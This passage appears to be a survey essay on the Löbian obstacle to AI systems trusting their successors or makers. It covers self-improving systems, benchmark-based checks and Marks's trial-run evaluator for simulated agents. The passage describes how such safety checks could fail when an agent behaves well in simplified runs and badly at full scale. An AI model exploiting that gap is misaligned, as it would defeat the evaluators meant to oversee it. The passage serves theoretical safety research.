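Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, read as a model's degree of belief in a fact, could predict its answers to questions that depend on that fact. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions that depended on one unknown fact, such as how likely it was or whether to bet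 on it, and held back some of the answers to test the predictions. The number predicted those answers well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder also point out that the incoherence people find in language models occurs in humans too.

These results fit the probabilistic view better than the view of an agent as a machine that prints theorems. A model with degrees of belief can be 99% confident that its maker reasons correctly without violating Löb's theorem. But the theorem would apply fully if a designer connected the same model to a proof checker and let it act only on what the checker accepted. The model would then only suggest proofs, and the checker's theory would determine what the combined system could prove about its maker. Whether the theorem applies to a system thus depends on the system's rule for accepting conclusions, which a designer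 can look up.

### Whether the obstacle matters for AI design

Designers who don't require proofs from their systems don't face the Löbian obstacle. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review programs that improve themselves. The strictest theoretical design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues find that working systems have given up such guarantees. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, relies on external benchmarks instead of proofs. So the obstacle hasn't stopped people from building self-improving systems, but a benchmark is a finite record of behaviour and has the weaknesses described above.

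The same disagreement appeared in an early online debate about MIRI's research. A critic who worked on program verification argued that an AI doesn't have to judge arbitrary successors, because it can choose ones that are easy to analyse. It could, for example, sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and check every possible move from one group to another. A defender answered that this works for the next program but not for the millionth, which a far cleverer program will have written on principles that the first designer doesn't understand. Only a general argument that safe programs build only safe programs would cover the millionth program, and that argument runs into the obstacle.

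The defender also doubted that ordinary reasoning could make each step safe enough. If every rewrite has one chance in a million of going wrong, a series of a million rewrites has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake, and a series of a billion has almost no chance. The critic wanted a concrete example of a realistic system that runs into the obstacle. The defender could offer only simplified models, arguing that nobody could yet write down a realistic self-rewriting AI. The critic's advice is of little use to a machine judging its maker, because the machine can't choose a maker that is easy to analyse. The defender's worry applies to such a machine only if the maker keeps changing or hands over to others.

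Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, extends the obstacle to language models. Marks treats such a model as a simulator that can represent many agents, some of which might simulate further agents. If simulating an agent amounts to creating one, each simulator is like a builder with a successor. Marks concludes that neither the model nor a simulated agent can prove, by inspecting a simulated agent's design, that the agent shares the right goals.

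The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The argument uses a model in which agents act only on proofs, but the characters a language model simulates rarely do. The step that Marks calls unprovable is also provable in some cases, for example if the simulator reasons in ZF and the simulated agent in PA. A reader of a forum post with the same argument objected that an AI would predict its successor with rough approximations, which is different from bringing it into existence. The post's author replied that even an approximate agent could have preferences that affect the real world.

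Marks proposes a trial run instead of a proof. A small simulator, too limited to contain a dangerous agent, first runs a simplified version of the request. An evaluator then decides whether a more powerful simulator may run it in full. Marks says this could fail if the evaluator misjudges the simplified agent, or if the agent behaves quite differently at full complexity. A maker who behaves well on small matters and badly on large ones would defeat a cautious machine in the same way.

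Demski's work on trust began with the obstacle, but he has since moved away from it. When he invited collaborators, a reader asked how much the obstacle still mattered and suggested studying systems in which some top level of the learning algorithm never changes. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem because results about probability seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to demand a proof for each action. But he doubted that a fixed top level would help with algorithms nobody understands, since they might contain inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. The probabilistic theorems he hopes for are still incomplete, as the sketches in *Understanding Trust* show.

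Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, although he hopes that Payor's lemma can replace the theorem there. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, also presents the theorem as a tool for cooperation. It suggests that programs that read each other's code are a natural model for AI agents that do business together. It also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked the Löbian argument by computer, and that supporters of a rival approach, simulation, consider simulation more robust and easier to understand than the Löbian approach.
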